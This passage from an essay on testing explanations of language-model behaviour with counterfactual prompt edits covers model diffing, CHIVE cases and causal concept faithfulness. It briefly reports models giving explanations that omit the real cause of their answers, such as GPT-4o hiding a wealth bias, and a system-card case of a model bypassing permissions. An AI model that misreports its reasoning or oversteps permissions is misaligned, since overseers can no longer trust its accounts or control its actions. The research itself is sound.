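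One set of prompts produced 135 hypotheses. If none were right and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about seven would pass. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It puts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no difference) in order from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ (k/135) × 0.05

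The first k hypotheses pass, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be flukes. An engineer who tries many prompt edits could use the same correction instead of a very high threshold.

To test the pipeline, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though the prompts were about other topics. They then examined three real modifications:

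| Modification | Hypotheses that passed, of 135 from prompts about personality and values | Hypotheses that passed, of 50 from prompts about people and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 |
| Editing ten facts directly in the weights | 41 | 37 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 |

The zero suggests that the method does not find differences where there are none. The strangest result came from fact editing, where one of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began steering unrelated conversations towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. A standard yes/no test had found almost no change.

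This approach suits causes in training, which editing a prompt cannot change. If OpenAI had compared models from before and after the reward for a "Nerdy" style, it might have noticed the goblin metaphors sooner, provided that the prompts gave the models a chance to use metaphors. But the comparison cannot show which part of a modification caused a difference. For example, the model trained on another model's reasoning also became more cautious about harm. Pope and colleagues suggest that this came from human feedback in the other model's training, but their method does not test that explanation.

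### Edits that change more than one thing

A prompt edit supports a causal claim only if it changes the suspected cause and nothing else that could affect the output, which is hard to guarantee with ordinary language. In one of CHIVE's cases, Gemma had to write an introduction for a story with the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented an account of the actor's secret charity work. When the investigator replaced "Crew" with "Fans", Gemma no longer mentioned charity. The proposed explanation was that the charity story depended on the headline naming a concrete group of people who could receive a donation. But the edit also replaced people who had worked with the actor with people who had not, and that difference could have caused the change instead.

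An investigator can address this by testing several edits that share only the suspected cause. "Neighbours" would name a concrete group who had not worked with the actor, while "Industry" would name a more abstract group that had. For randomNum, the investigator tried five pairs of names, and the error rate was higher when the names suggested limits more strongly. Coincidence could explain one of those results, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

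Mayne and colleagues object that single edits can be too simple or unrealistic. Changing one fact about a cancer patient, for example, may produce a combination that makes no medical sense, so they use real records that differ in at most two attributes. These records test an explanation on the cases users will actually meet, which makes them better for finding out whether it is useful. But if both attributes differ and the answer changes, nobody can tell which was responsible, so controlled edits are better for checking whether the explanation names a cause.

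### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A false explanation can produce many correct predictions. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. Anyone who took this as the reason for the choice would correctly predict that the model would choose the show again after most small edits to the prompt. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

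Pope and colleagues found something similar with their planted personas. Hypotheses that missed the persona still distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that identified it. Most of the misses described related but less specific traits. Pope and colleagues therefore say that a hypothesis that passes their test reliably indicates a difference between the models, but does not necessarily explain it accurately.

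Researchers can test rival explanations by choosing edits for which the explanations predict different outputs. Moving the show separates "it is famous" from "it comes first", while changing the length of the story does not. It also helps to measure how much the explanation improves predictions over those made without it, because this gives no credit for predictions that anyone could have made. Neither method can distinguish explanations that predict the same output for every possible prompt, such as a filter that checks for both trigger phrases and one that stops at the first match. Choosing between those requires interventions inside the system. The difference matters to an engineer who has to repair the filter, but not to one who only wants to rewrite the prompt.

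### Why not just run the edit?

An engineer can run the edited prompt instead of predicting its result, and Karvonen and colleagues concede that doing well on their test has no practical use in itself. They defend the test as a proxy for how well a method handles questions whose answers nobody can check, which is also the argument for tests with planted causes. Anthropic uses activation-reading tools for such questions in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

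The proxy is imperfect, partly because most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and more sophisticated behaviour might leave clearer traces in the activations. A commentary in the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* adds that the test inevitably favours methods that use only inputs and outputs, because every cause in it is something an experimenter can edit. Interpretability should be most useful where editing fails. For example, it would be very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model believes it could really kill someone.

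Even so, the claims in system cards often depend on an unstated counterfactual. "The model viewed its bypass of the permissions as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have left the permissions alone had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that these tools provide only suggestive evidence for causal claims, which seems right because the tools so rarely connected a cause to its effect.

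Explanations are also useful because an engineer can run any particular edit, but not all of them, and a good explanation covers thousands of edits at once. Suggesting possible causes may be easy. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In at least 6 of 10 attempts at each case, the cause was among the model's first three guesses. If plausible candidates are this easy to generate, most of the value lies in finding out which are right, and experiments are the best available way to do that.

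### Can predictions test an order of causes?

Judging CHIVE's claims correctly, as they stand, doesn't show that a predictor knows which cause had the larger effect, because a claim is true whether the edit changes the behaviour rate by 50 percentage points or by 90.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, come closer with a measure called causal concept faithfulness. They compare how much each concept in a question affects a model's answers with how often the model's explanations cite it. The effect of a concept is

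effect = average of D(answers to the edited question, answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The average is over the alternative values of the concept. Faithfulness is the correlation between these effects and the share of explanations that cite each concept. It is 1 if explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite the concepts that have the smallest effects.

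In one question, a rich man checks the oven temperature at a bake sale while a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is incompetent. The figures for GPT-4o were:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0% |

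The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because they combine information across questions to make the estimates more stable. GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose between the men, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who asked for help. Its explanations put a nearly irrelevant cause first and left out the main one.

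Across 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models with confidence. For example, the range for GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions was 0.42 to 1.00. The method also fails in some cases where concepts are correlated. It credits a cause by how often explanations cite it, so two causes that appear in every explanation get equal credit even if one is always ranked first.

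A direct test would be to ask a predictor which of two edits reduces the behaviour more. The right answer is hard to measure, because ranking causes often takes far more data than identifying them. When the investigator replaced only max in randomNum, the error rate fell to 17%, and when it replaced only min, the rate fell to 7%. This suggests that min matters more, but the difference is only three responses out of 30. If the true rates are 17% and 7%, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 160 responses to each version.

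With enough data, such a test could validate a ranking of causes by size of effect. How surprising a cause is depends on who is asking, and the normalised gain can be used to measure this by telling the asker one cause and seeing how much their predictions improve. The cause that helps most is then listed first. A cause the asker already suspected would improve their predictions very little, and so would a surprising fact that had no effect on the output, such as a stray tab character.

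That order would still depend on which edits the asker had to predict. Hearing about the parameter names would help most if most of the edits renamed the parameters of randomNum, but it would hardly help if most of them added an instruction to look for bugs. Chen and colleagues say that users and developers should decide which changed inputs they care about. Testing an order of causes therefore requires choosing a set of edits first, just as calling a cause abnormal requires first choosing a reference distribution.
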